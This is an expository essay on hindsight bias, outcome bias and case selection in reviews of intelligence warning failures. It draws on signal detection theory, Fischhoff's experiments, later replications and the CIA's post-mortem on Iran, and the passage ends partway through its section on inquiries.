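# Hindsight bias and the selective investigation of intelligence failures

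## The four outcomes of a warning decision

Strategic warning is the branch of intelligence work that alerts a government's leaders to a possible attack early enough for them to act. When it fails badly, as it did before Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, officials and historians search the files to find out why. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these investigations since the 1970s. They ask how far someone who knows the outcome can judge the people who did not, and how much can be learned about warning from disasters alone.

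Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, separates strategic from tactical warning in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). Tactical warning comes when the attack has begun or the attacking forces can no longer be called back, and it leaves almost no time to move defences. Strategic warning leaves time for military countermeasures and sometimes for diplomacy. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), Grabo traces strategic warning as a speciality to the early Cold War, when American officials feared another Pearl Harbor, this time with long-range modern weapons. Analysts began to draw up indicator lists of steps a state might take before going to war, such as calling up reserves, requisitioning transport and moving units from their home stations to forward positions.

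In the United States, an interagency Watch Committee met weekly, or more often in a crisis, from 1950 until 1975. A National Intelligence Officer for Warning was responsible for warning from 1978 to 2011, according to Ikani (2025) in *Beyond the Binary*. In Britain, the assessments staff of the Cabinet Office warns of threats to the country's interests, and NATO also has a warning system. These bodies normally send leaders a series of reports and estimates rather than one dramatic message. The reports may grow firmer as the danger grows, and each is a judgment of probability, even when its wording ("likely", "we believe") leaves the number unstated.

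A post-mortem is a formal review of what analysts and officials knew, judged and reported before an event, done to explain why it was a surprise and to prepare for the next one. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, draw four recurring causes from such reviews: deception by the attacker, a belief that the event could not happen, leaders busy with something else, and organisations that did not share fragments of information. Reviewers have the advantage of hindsight over the analysts they review. As Grabo points out, they can also read material that reached nobody in time, such as foreign newspapers still waiting for a translator.

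### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

In the simplest warning decision, analysts either warn or stay silent, and the attack either comes or does not. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, proposes scoring intelligence analysts on the four possible outcomes, using signal detection theory, which grew out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft on radar. A *hit* is a warning followed by the event it warned of. A *miss* is an event that happened without an adequate warning. A *false alarm* is a warning that no event followed, and a *correct silence* is no warning and no event.

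A false alarm is any warning that nothing followed, whatever the reason, so the category includes some sound warnings as well as analysts' mistakes. In the first winter of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings that reached the Dutch came from the deputy head of German military intelligence and were right when he gave them. Grabo writes that by the time the attack came on 10 May 1940, the earlier warnings had caused so much disbelief that neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces. A warning can also prevent the attack it predicts, if the threatened government responds and the attacker then decides not to proceed.

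Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, because a warning may be accurate but late, or timely but disbelieved. In early 2022, American intelligence described the coming Russian invasion of Ukraine in detail. The American government accepted the warning, but the French and German governments did not, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. The objection is fair, and diagnosing a particular case requires these finer distinctions. But four outcomes are enough for counting cases, and much of the difficulty in learning from disasters lies in counting them.

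### A worked example

Suppose a government's analysts look at 10,000 tense situations, such as border incidents, large exercises and talks that break down. Of these, 200 end in an attack, so the *base rate*, the share of situations that lead to the event, is 2 per cent. The analysts warn whenever they see one sign, X, and otherwise say nothing. X appears before 80 per cent of attacks and in 20 per cent of the situations that stay quiet. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because nobody keeps an agreed list of tense situations.

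| | Attack follows | No attack follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X appears, analysts warn | 160 hits | 1,960 false alarms | 2,120 |
| X is absent, analysts stay silent | 40 misses | 7,840 correct silences | 7,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

X is a fairly good sign of an attack. It appears before four attacks in five, and is four times as likely to appear before an attack as in a quiet situation. But only 160 of the 2,120 warnings come true, about 7.5 per cent, or about twelve false alarms for every hit. Because the base rate of attacks is low, with 49 quiet situations for every attack, even a modest error rate in quiet situations produces far more false alarms than hits.

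Even a much better instrument would produce many false alarms. McClelland gives the example of a drug test that detects 95 per cent of users and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of everyone else. If 1,000 employees take the test and 20 of them use drugs, it flags 19 users and 49 non-users, so someone who tests positive has a 28 per cent chance of being a user. Attacks are also rare, and McClelland advises intelligence agencies to tell their customers to expect many false alarms for each real detection.

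The share of correct calls also doesn't show how well the analysts are doing. In the example, they are right 8,000 times in 10,000. An office that never warned of anything would miss every attack but still be right 9,800 times.

### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

The *warning threshold* is how probable an attack must look before analysts issue a warning. In the example, analysts face only two situations. The chance of an attack is about 7.5 per cent if X is present and about 0.5 per cent (40 in 7,880) if it is absent. The threshold they set determines whether they issue a warning in each situation.

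| Warning threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 200 | 0 | 9,800 |
| 5% | 160 | 40 | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0 | 9,800 | 0 |

With a threshold of 10 per cent, X is never enough, so the analysts never warn. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, they warn every time. Real evidence comes in finer degrees than one sign that is either present or absent, so a real office has many more thresholds to choose from, but it faces the same trade-off. Lowering the threshold means warning in some situations where the analysts would previously have kept quiet. If an attack follows, a miss becomes a hit. If no attack follows, a correct silence becomes a false alarm. With the evidence held fixed, a lower threshold can therefore only reduce misses and can only add false alarms.

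Better evidence, where analysts can get it, can reduce both misses and false alarms. If they found a sign that appeared before 90 per cent of attacks and in only 10 per cent of quiet situations, warning on that sign alone would give 20 misses and 980 false alarms, an improvement on both counts. McClelland stresses the difference between how well analysts can tell a coming attack from a quiet situation and how readily they warn. An agency that misses fewer attacks after a reform may have become better at telling the two situations apart, or it may only be warning more readily, and it is impossible to determine which from its misses alone.

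Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) bases the warning threshold on the losses from alerts and from surprise attacks. In the model, every alert causes some loss, whether it proves true or false (lost training, for example), and an attack that comes without enough notice causes a much larger one. If we ignore timing and assume that a prompt alert averts the whole loss from an attack, warning is worthwhile when *p* × *v* is greater than *q*, where *p* is the probability of attack, *v* is the loss from being surprised and *q* is the loss from an alert. The threshold is therefore *q*/*v*. If *v* is twenty times *q*, the threshold is 5 per cent, and the analysts in the example are right to warn on X even though more than nine in ten of their warnings are not followed by an attack.

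In the full model, the analyst can also wait for more evidence, but waiting may leave too little time to respond. The model assumes that the analyst and the leader agree on how bad each outcome would be, though in reality they may well disagree.

Grabo reaches a similar view from experience. She thinks the navy would probably have dispersed the fleet if analysts had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor. Yet she rejects the idea that warning analysts should always report the worst case, because leaders would soon stop listening. Each false alarm may make the next warning less believable, and assigning a fixed loss to every alert leaves out this effect.

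Thresholds also change, and a conspicuous miss may be one cause. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles into the USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors; the crew had tracked the aircraft without judging it hostile. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the attack on the *Stark* probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. Two incidents cannot establish that, though laboratory experiments show that people shift their thresholds when the relative severity of misses and false alarms changes.

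### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the analyst's side of this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence that pointed to the coming attack *signals*, and the mass of irrelevant or misleading material around it *noise*. She examined what American officials had in front of them before 7 December 1941 and found plenty of relevant material, but it was scattered among the intelligence offices of separate armed services and outweighed by evidence for other readings. The usual complaint had been that Washington lacked information or ignored it. In the setting of the time, she wrote, the supposedly plain warnings were "not merely ambiguous but occasionally inconsistent with such an attack", a verdict Robert Zarate quotes in his introduction to Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009).

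The worked example also contains noise. An analyst looking at X sees exactly the same thing in the 160 situations that end in attack and the 1,960 that do not. Anyone can separate the two groups, and call the 160 signals, only after the outcomes are known.

Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor and concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence deserved far more weight than it got. The silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. They suggest that careful reasoning about probabilities might have given leaders something useful even though each possible attack looked fairly unlikely. They may be right, but they knew where the fleet had been, and it is hard to say how prominent the silence would have looked to a modeller who didn't.

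Wohlstetter's book influenced much of the work that followed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran experiments to test whether people who know an outcome exaggerate how predictable it was. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early papers, he says her book "strongly influenced" his doctoral dissertation. He drew on her account of how Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander at Pearl Harbor, was blamed for missing signals that had been buried in noise. The political scientist Richard Betts, who argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable, also built on her study.

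### Two problems to keep apart

In *The Intelligence of Stupidity* (1979), the political scientist Steve Chan warned that retrospective case studies of warning failures contain important biases and that readers should treat their explanations with caution. Two separate problems call for this caution.

One error is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was beforehand. In each of the 40 misses in the example, X was absent, the chance of an attack was about one in 200, and silence was the right decision by the analysts' own rule. A reviewer who knows that the attack came may find it hard to believe that it ever looked so unlikely, and so may judge the decision wrongly.

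The other mistake is *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing cases because of how they turned out. An inquiry that studies only misses examines 40 of the 10,000 situations. It may find that a second sign, Y, was present in most of the 40, but it cannot tell how often Y was present in the other 9,960. The same mistake can also make people look better than they should. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) gives the example of people who credit investment advisers with predicting a market crash but never ask how many other crashes the advisers predicted.

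Hindsight bias and selective investigation also need different remedies. A reviewer free of hindsight bias would still learn nothing about the false alarms from the 40 files. Drawing files at random from all 10,000 would include false alarms, but a reviewer who knew how each case ended could still find every outcome obvious.

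## Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias

Historians had remarked that knowing an outcome makes the past look more orderly than it was, but their evidence was anecdotal. It did not show whether their confidence came from knowing the outcome or from understanding the events better. Baruch Fischhoff tested the idea as a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He told some people the outcome of an event, withheld it from others, and compared how likely each group thought the outcome had been.

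*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff expected to find *creeping determinism*, his name for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. This differs from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. Someone can deny that an event was bound to happen and still overestimate how likely it was.

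### Experiment 1: judging with the outcome known

Each participant read a description of an event, about 150 words long, with four possible outcomes. One passage described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their troops suffered from extremes of heat and cold. The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. Fischhoff chose events obscure enough that the participants, students at two Israeli universities, would not know the real outcomes.

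Fischhoff divided the readers at random into five groups. One group read the passage alone. The other four read the same passage with a final sentence saying which of the four outcomes had occurred, and for three of these groups that sentence was false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage and rated how relevant each fact in it had been. About 370 students took part. He ran the experiment six times with different events and classes, which gave 24 comparisons between informed and uninformed readers.

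In all 24 comparisons, readers told an outcome rated it as more probable, on average, than uninformed readers did. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. It was largest for a British victory over the Gurkhas, in the group of English-speaking students whose estimates appear below.

| Outcome of the Gurkha war | Estimate by readers given no outcome | Estimate by readers given this outcome | Rise in points |
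|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

The informed estimates come from four separate groups and add up to about 171 per cent. All four groups read the same passage, which cannot have made all the endings that likely at once. Each group had only about 20 members, so any single figure in the table is imprecise, and the agreement across 24 comparisons is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

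Only 2.1 per cent of informed readers gave the reported outcome a probability of 100 per cent, and most thought another outcome was possible.

Fischhoff also calculated how much the report changed the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of a British victory rose from about 0.51 (33.8 to 66.2) to about 1.34 (57.2 to 42.8), so the report multiplied them by 2.6. Over the 24 outcomes, the multiplier ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96. It tended to be higher for outcomes that the uninformed readers thought unlikely.

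That tendency is worrying for anyone who reviews surprise attacks, which looked unlikely beforehand. But the least likely outcome in the experiment started at 6.3 per cent, whereas the chance of attack when sign X was absent, in the previous section's worked example, was about 0.5 per cent. We cannot tell from these data how much larger such a small chance would seem in hindsight.

The outcome readers were given also changed which facts they considered relevant. One sentence in the passage said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, Hebrew-speaking readers given no outcome rated this fact 4.28. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. The average relevance rating for the whole passage hardly differed between groups, so readers were re-sorting the facts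 rather than finding all of them more relevant. Wohlstetter had described the same re-sorting of signals and noise after Pearl Harbor.

### Experiments 2 and 3: setting the outcome aside

Experiment 1 alone does not show that anyone made a mistake, because people should learn from outcomes. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn holding an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red balls and two blue ones, putting each back, and an observer estimates a 50 per cent chance that the next ball will be blue. If it is blue, the observer should raise that estimate for later draws, since the result is evidence about the mix. An observer who first thought every mix equally likely should raise it to 57 per cent.

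In the same way, a reader who hears that the Gurkhas won may learn something true about mountain warfare. Nobody knows the real probability of a Gurkha victory in 1814, so nobody can prove that the informed readers' estimates were too high.

People who learn an outcome may not notice that it has changed their judgment, and may believe they would have judged the same way without it. Fischhoff tested this in Experiment 2. He gave 80 students in a statistics class all four events, each with one outcome presented as true, and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The estimates of the uninformed readers in Experiment 1 served as the correct answers. Students who understood how the outcome had affected them could have allowed for it and matched those estimates.

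Readers asked to ignore the reported outcome still gave it a higher probability than uninformed readers had in 13 of 16 comparisons. The average rise was 9.2 points, compared with 10.8 when readers were free to use the outcome, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of relevance followed the same pattern. Students who had read of a British victory thought they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution even without knowing the outcome.

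The result was uneven. For the Gurkha war, the average rise in Experiment 2 was only about one point, and informed readers gave two of the four reported outcomes lower probabilities than uninformed readers did. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 people in a group. He also took his uninformed readers from Experiment 1 instead of randomly assigning people to know or not know the outcome, which weakens the comparison.

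In Experiment 3, Fischhoff told 94 students in another statistics class that students elsewhere had judged the same events without knowing the outcomes, and asked them to guess those students' answers. He gave some of the 94 a supposed outcome and gave the rest none. Those given an outcome guessed a higher probability for it than the others did in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. For a British victory, the average guess was 26.4 per cent among those given no outcome and 39.4 per cent among those told that the British had won.

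The argument depends on these two experiments. Someone who says "I now think this attack was more likely than I used to" may simply have learned from it. But "I would have thought so at the time" and "they must have thought so at the time" are claims about a past state of mind, and Fischhoff's students consistently erred in one direction when they made such claims. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also titled *Hindsight Bias*, make the same distinction. Knowing an outcome helps people decide what to do next, but it misleads them when they use it to judge what someone could have known earlier.

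Experiment 3 is also the closest of the three to a post-mortem, whose writers have to judge what other people could have seen.

### Remembered predictions of Nixon's trips

It is hard to imagine not knowing an outcome, but people might be better at remembering what they thought before they knew it. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, a colleague at the Hebrew University, tested this in a 1975 journal article. Before President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme.

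Two weeks to several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to fill in the questionnaire again with their original probabilities. Students who could not remember a figure were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. Only then did the researchers ask which events the students believed had happened.

For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the 116 students who completed both stages tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. (The count leaves out students whose errors leaned neither way.) The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, a difference of borderline statistical significance. For events they believed had *not* happened, only 57 per cent remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close to what chance would produce.

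Fischhoff and Beyth had not expected this asymmetry. They suggested that people pay less attention to things that don't happen. They also suggested that Nixon's trips were unusual, because observers had expected more results than the trips produced and may have remembered being surprised. If the asymmetry is general, hindsight would distort judgments of false alarms, which end in a non-event, less than it distorts judgments of misses, but one study of two presidential visits is weak evidence that the asymmetry is general.

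They also looked at how surprising the events had been. The original predictions were fairly accurate overall, but too confident that unlikely events would not happen. The students later reported that 10 per cent of the events to which they had given no chance had happened. In the remembered predictions there were almost no such surprises, as very few events with a remembered probability below 30 per cent had happened.

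A forecaster who misremembers a prediction may draw the wrong lesson from it. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gave an event a 30 per cent chance, was caught unprepared, and later remembers having said 50 per cent. The forecaster resolves to prepare next time for anything with an even chance. But the next event of the same kind will again seem to have a 30 per cent chance beforehand, so the forecaster will again be unprepared. In the terms of the worked example, the forecaster has adjusted the warning threshold to fit the misremembered probability instead of the original estimate.

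Making a prediction did little to protect students from the bias. The researchers also asked students who had made no predictions what they would have predicted. Their answers differed from the other students' typical forecasts in the same direction, and by about as much, as those students' recollections of their own forecasts did.

### Explanations

Fischhoff favoured the simplest explanation, which he called assimilation. When people hear an outcome, they immediately try to fit it into a coherent whole with everything else they know about the event. They give more weight to facts that lead towards the outcome and less to the others. Making sense of the past is so natural that people don't notice they are doing it, which would explain why the students in Experiments 2 and 3 failed to correct for what they knew.

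Assimilation would also affect the rules of thumb people use to estimate probabilities. People tend to think an outcome likely if it resembles the situation that produced it, or if they can easily imagine how it came about. Once they have rearranged the facts around the outcome, it seems to fit the situation better and the alternatives become harder to imagine. Fischhoff also considered that people may reason backwards from the outcome to its causes, as someone who solves a maze from the exit never sees the wrong turns.

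Anchoring is a rival explanation of hindsight bias, though both mechanisms can operate together. People who make an estimate often begin from a prominent number and adjust it too little. A reader who knows that the British won may start from 100 per cent and not come down far enough. A student trying to remember an earlier forecast about Nixon's trip may start from what now seems likely and stop short of the original figure.

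Later research gives assimilation considerable support. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen and then reported their thoughts about the company. Most of each person's thoughts agreed with the result that person had been given. Several studies also found that surprising outcomes can increase hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise.

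Hindsight bias depends on how easily people can explain an outcome, as well as on the explanation itself. In experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people who had to give two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten. Two reasons come to mind easily, and people take the ease as a sign that the outcome was predictable. When the experimenters led participants to attribute the feeling of ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, the effect disappeared.

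Motives may also contribute to hindsight bias, since people like to think of the world as orderly and of themselves as perceptive. But the bias appeared even among students in Jerusalem, who had little stake in whether the Gurkhas won in 1814.

### The size of the effect

Psychologists often measure an effect by *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual answers. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If answers follow a bell curve, this means that a person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a person who doesn't in about 61 out of 100 randomly chosen pairs. With no effect, the number would be 50.

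In an earlier analysis, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies, found an average correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. A correlation of 0.17 between two groups of equal size corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35, so the two analyses found similar effects and differ mostly in how they describe them.

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated how many people would decide differently because of the bias. The minimum was zero, and the maximum ranged from 7 to 27 per cent, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned about. These figures count against the idea that hindsight makes fair judgment impossible. But an official judged by a panel still has reason to care if even a tenth of its members would change their verdict because they knew the outcome.

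Averages over such varied studies may not fit surprise attacks. Both analyses found unusually large effects in studies that used almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. A surprise attack is a real event with a very bad outcome, so these findings suggest that the bias in a review of one would be below average. But reviewers know the outcome for months, a condition that a half-hour laboratory study does not reproduce.

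### Replications

In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's Experiment 2 as closely as they could with 890 participants. They found the bias with an average *d* of 0.60, well above the average in the meta-analyses. They also repeated an experiment that Paul Slovic and Fischhoff published in 1977 on how people judge the results of scientific studies. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an average *d* of 0.40 for this replication, which had 608 participants.

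FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications that lists two failures beside Chen and colleagues' success in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Pinto (2024) reported one, and Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) reported the other in a preprint. They registered their plan in advance, repeated Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil, and found no significant difference between the judgments of people who knew the outcome and people who did not.

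Counting two failures and one success is probably misleading. Pinto and Seda et al. both tested the same experiment, added a measure of depressive symptoms, and reported the main result in almost identical sentences. The two reports most likely come from one Brazilian project and may describe some or all of the same participants, though this is unconfirmed. Until someone establishes that the samples are separate, it is safer to count the two reports as one failure.

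That failure is also not entirely clear-cut. When Seda and colleagues pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they found a small effect in the expected direction (*d* = 0.12). They report a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. The estimate would normally fall near the middle of such an interval, but 0.12 is far from it, so at least one of the figures may be a misprint. As printed, the interval excludes zero, which suggests a weak effect in Brazil rather than none.

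Even so, the upper end of the interval is well below Chen and colleagues' 0.60. If the figures are right, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and differences between the participants or in the translated material may account for some of it. The Brazilian study used neutral outcomes and asked people to imagine not knowing the answer, so it has no direct bearing on the memory errors that Fischhoff and Beyth found.

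In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that later studies found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. The meta-analyses and the large replication also support the existence of the bias. Its size in any particular setting is much less certain, so the 10.8 points from Experiment 1 should not be used as a fixed correction to a reviewer's estimate.

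### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Researchers now divide hindsight bias into three parts. *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own earlier judgment, as the students did with Nixon's trips. *Perceived inevitability* is the belief that the event was inevitable or very likely under the circumstances. *Perceived foreseeability* is the belief that one knew or could have known it would happen. Roese and Vohs sum these up as "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen".

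Misremembered forecasts, claims that an event was inevitable, and claims that it was foreseeable each need a different check. If an official wrote in November that an attack was unlikely but recalls in January having called it a real danger, investigators can correct the memory from the file, but no file can settle whether the attack was inevitable. An attack might also have been nearly inevitable, because the enemy had firmly decided on it, yet almost impossible to foresee from outside.

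Roese and Vohs arrange the three parts of hindsight bias as levels, with memory at the bottom, inevitability in the middle and foreseeability at the top. They propose that people who believe an event was foreseeable also tend to believe it was inevitable, but not the reverse. They admit that the evidence is sparse. It comes largely from experiments in 2010 in which different manipulations affected different parts of the bias.

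Separating the parts of hindsight bias helps explain some contradictory findings about failure. Several studies found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, while others found more. For instance, Benjamin Netanyahu's supporters showed more of it after his defeat in the 1999 Israeli election than his opponents did. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had some control over a failure protect themselves by saying that nobody could have foreseen it. Bystanders don't need that protection, and they can feel perceptive by saying that they knew. Both groups may see the event as inevitable once they can explain it.

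Hindsight bias also varies with the person judging. *Hindsight Bias in Depression* reports two experiments in which people imagined everyday scenarios that ended well or badly. Those with more depressive symptoms judged the bad endings, but not the good ones, more foreseeable and more inevitable. Seda and colleagues found no link between hindsight bias and depressive symptoms in Brazil, but they used neutral outcomes, so the results do not conflict.

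### Outcome bias

A reviewer who correctly estimates how likely an event was beforehand can still judge a decision unfairly because of *outcome bias*. This is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what could be known when it was made. Bernstein (2016) lists it among the many "aliases" of hindsight bias, and the two often occur together, but hindsight bias distorts the estimate of how predictable the event was rather than the judgment of the decision.

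Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that cures most patients and kills 5 in 100, and everyone agrees on these figures. One patient recovers and another, with the same condition and odds, dies. Anyone who thinks the surgeon decided well in one case and badly in the other shows outcome bias. This can happen without hindsight bias, because the observer may fully accept the stated risk.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in 1988. In their first experiment, 20 participants rated the quality of medical decisions, and each participant saw both versions of a decision, one that turned out well and one that turned out badly. They gave the same decision better ratings when it had turned out well.

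Twenty participants is a very small sample, and seeing both versions may affect how people answer. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version and so could not compare the two. A bad outcome again lowered the rating of the decision.

Some attention to outcomes is reasonable. If a reviewer doesn't know what an official knew, a bad result is weak evidence that the official overlooked something, and a long run of bad results is stronger evidence. Outcomes add little when the reviewer has the whole file and can judge the reasoning directly.

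The two errors would look different in a review of the 40 misses in the worked example, where the chance of attack had been about one in 200. A reviewer with hindsight bias believes the analysts faced a chance more like one in ten. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts one in 200 and agrees that the threshold was sensible, but still calls the silence a bad decision because people died. Better evidence about the original odds would not change the second reviewer's judgment.

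### Remedies

Experiment 2 showed that telling people to disregard the outcome does little to reduce hindsight bias. Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect either.

The remedy with the best record is to make people explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. These physicians showed less hindsight bias than the rest, though it did not disappear. Similar exercises reduced the bias in studies of auditing, legal judgment and political analysis.

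In the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not produce smaller effects than the others. Roese and Vohs, however, call considering alternatives consistently effective. Both may be right, because the meta-analysis combined every kind of attempt, including kinds that fail, and compared studies that also differed in other ways. But the claim that considering alternatives works in general rests more on individual experiments than on the pooled evidence.

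Considering alternative outcomes can also backfire. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth way events might have gone may take the difficulty as proof that there was no other way. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives.

The effect of imagining alternatives also depends on which alternative people imagine. Imagining that the attack might not have come can make it seem less inevitable, but imagining that it would have failed if someone had translated a particular message can make it seem more so, because the missed translation neatly explains what happened. Roese and Vohs report that such thoughts can increase hindsight bias when the imagined change gives a satisfying explanation of the real outcome. Reviewers look for this kind of explanation, so they may become more certain that the event was predictable if they are asked only what should have been done differently.

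Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task. According to Roese and Vohs, the 2004 meta-analysis, which used a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and bias.

In his retrospective, Fischhoff suggests, with appropriate caution, that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce the bias. Recording predictions with their probabilities and dates is a simpler remedy for memory distortion. Fischhoff and Beyth could measure their students' errors only because they had kept the original questionnaires. A written forecast of 30 per cent stops anyone from remembering it as 50, but a reviewer who reads it after an attack still has to decide whether 30 per cent was reasonable at the time.

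## How hindsight affects an intelligence inquiry

Members of an inquiry have thousands of documents instead of a 150-word passage. They have to choose which documents to read, decide which facts in them mattered, estimate how likely the attack looked beforehand, and say who was at fault. Knowing the outcome can distort each of these steps.

### Heuer's three claims

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, introduced intelligence analysts to Fischhoff's experiments in a 1978 article, which the CIA later published as a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer claimed that analysts overrate the accuracy of their past judgments, that the officials who read their reports underrate how much they learned from them, and that overseers, who carry out post-mortems, overrate how foreseeable events were. If he is right, officials and overseers underrate analysts' work.

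Heuer based his claim about analysts on the study of Nixon's trips and his claim about overseers on the Gurkha experiments. He overstated one result by writing that learning an outcome roughly doubled its perceived probability, when in Fischhoff's data only the odds doubled.

The claim about officials rests on another experiment by Fischhoff, from 1976. About 320 people answered 75 factual questions from almanacs and encyclopedias, and gave the probability, from 50 to 100 per cent, that each answer was right. Some then saw 25 of the questions again, with or without the correct answers marked, and tried to reproduce their earlier responses. Others received 25 new questions of similar difficulty with the correct answers marked, and had to respond as they would have without the marked answers.

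People given new questions with the correct answers marked assigned those answers higher probabilities than they plausibly could have unaided. This happened on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and 20 of 25 in another. They overestimated what they had already known, so they underestimated what the marked answers had taught them. An official who tells an inquiry that the intelligence reports contained nothing new may be making the same mistake. But almanac questions produce unusually large hindsight effects, and an official who has followed a country for years may already have known what the reports said.

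Heuer had little evidence from analysts. He wanted to compare their original estimates with their recollections, but CIA estimates seldom gave a numerical probability, and it was often uncertain whether the predicted event had happened. He eventually found several analysts who had made usable estimates on two subjects. By his own account the results were not clear-cut, though they tended to show the bias. He expected professionals to show more of it than students because their careers depend on being right, but he had no data to support that.

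### Choosing and reading the files

The CIA's post-mortem on Iran shows how the files can mislead a reviewer. In early 1979 a popular movement led by Ayatollah Khomeini overthrew the Shah, an American ally whom the agency had expected to survive. The head of the CIA's analytical branch had already asked the political scientist Robert Jervis to find out why its analysts were slow to see the danger. Jervis worked with John Devlin, a senior analyst close to retirement, and their study has since been declassified (National Security Archive, 2019).

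Devlin and Jervis (1979) point out in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* that a reviewer can read the material in a coherent order, whereas the analysts received it in fragments, often late, and had to write to a deadline. In mid-September 1978, for example, several items in the CIA's daily bulletin implied that the Shah would fail to win over the moderate clergy. Anyone who reads these items together can see a pessimistic message, but the bulletin's readers saw them one at a time and had to draw the conclusion themselves.

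Devlin and Jervis also saw a pattern in reports about the Shah's mood once they had separated them from the other material. Over several months, visitors had found him depressed and uncertain instead of forceful. Investigators separate reports in this way whenever they request all the documents on a topic, but nobody in the summer of 1978 knew that the Shah's mood was the topic to request.

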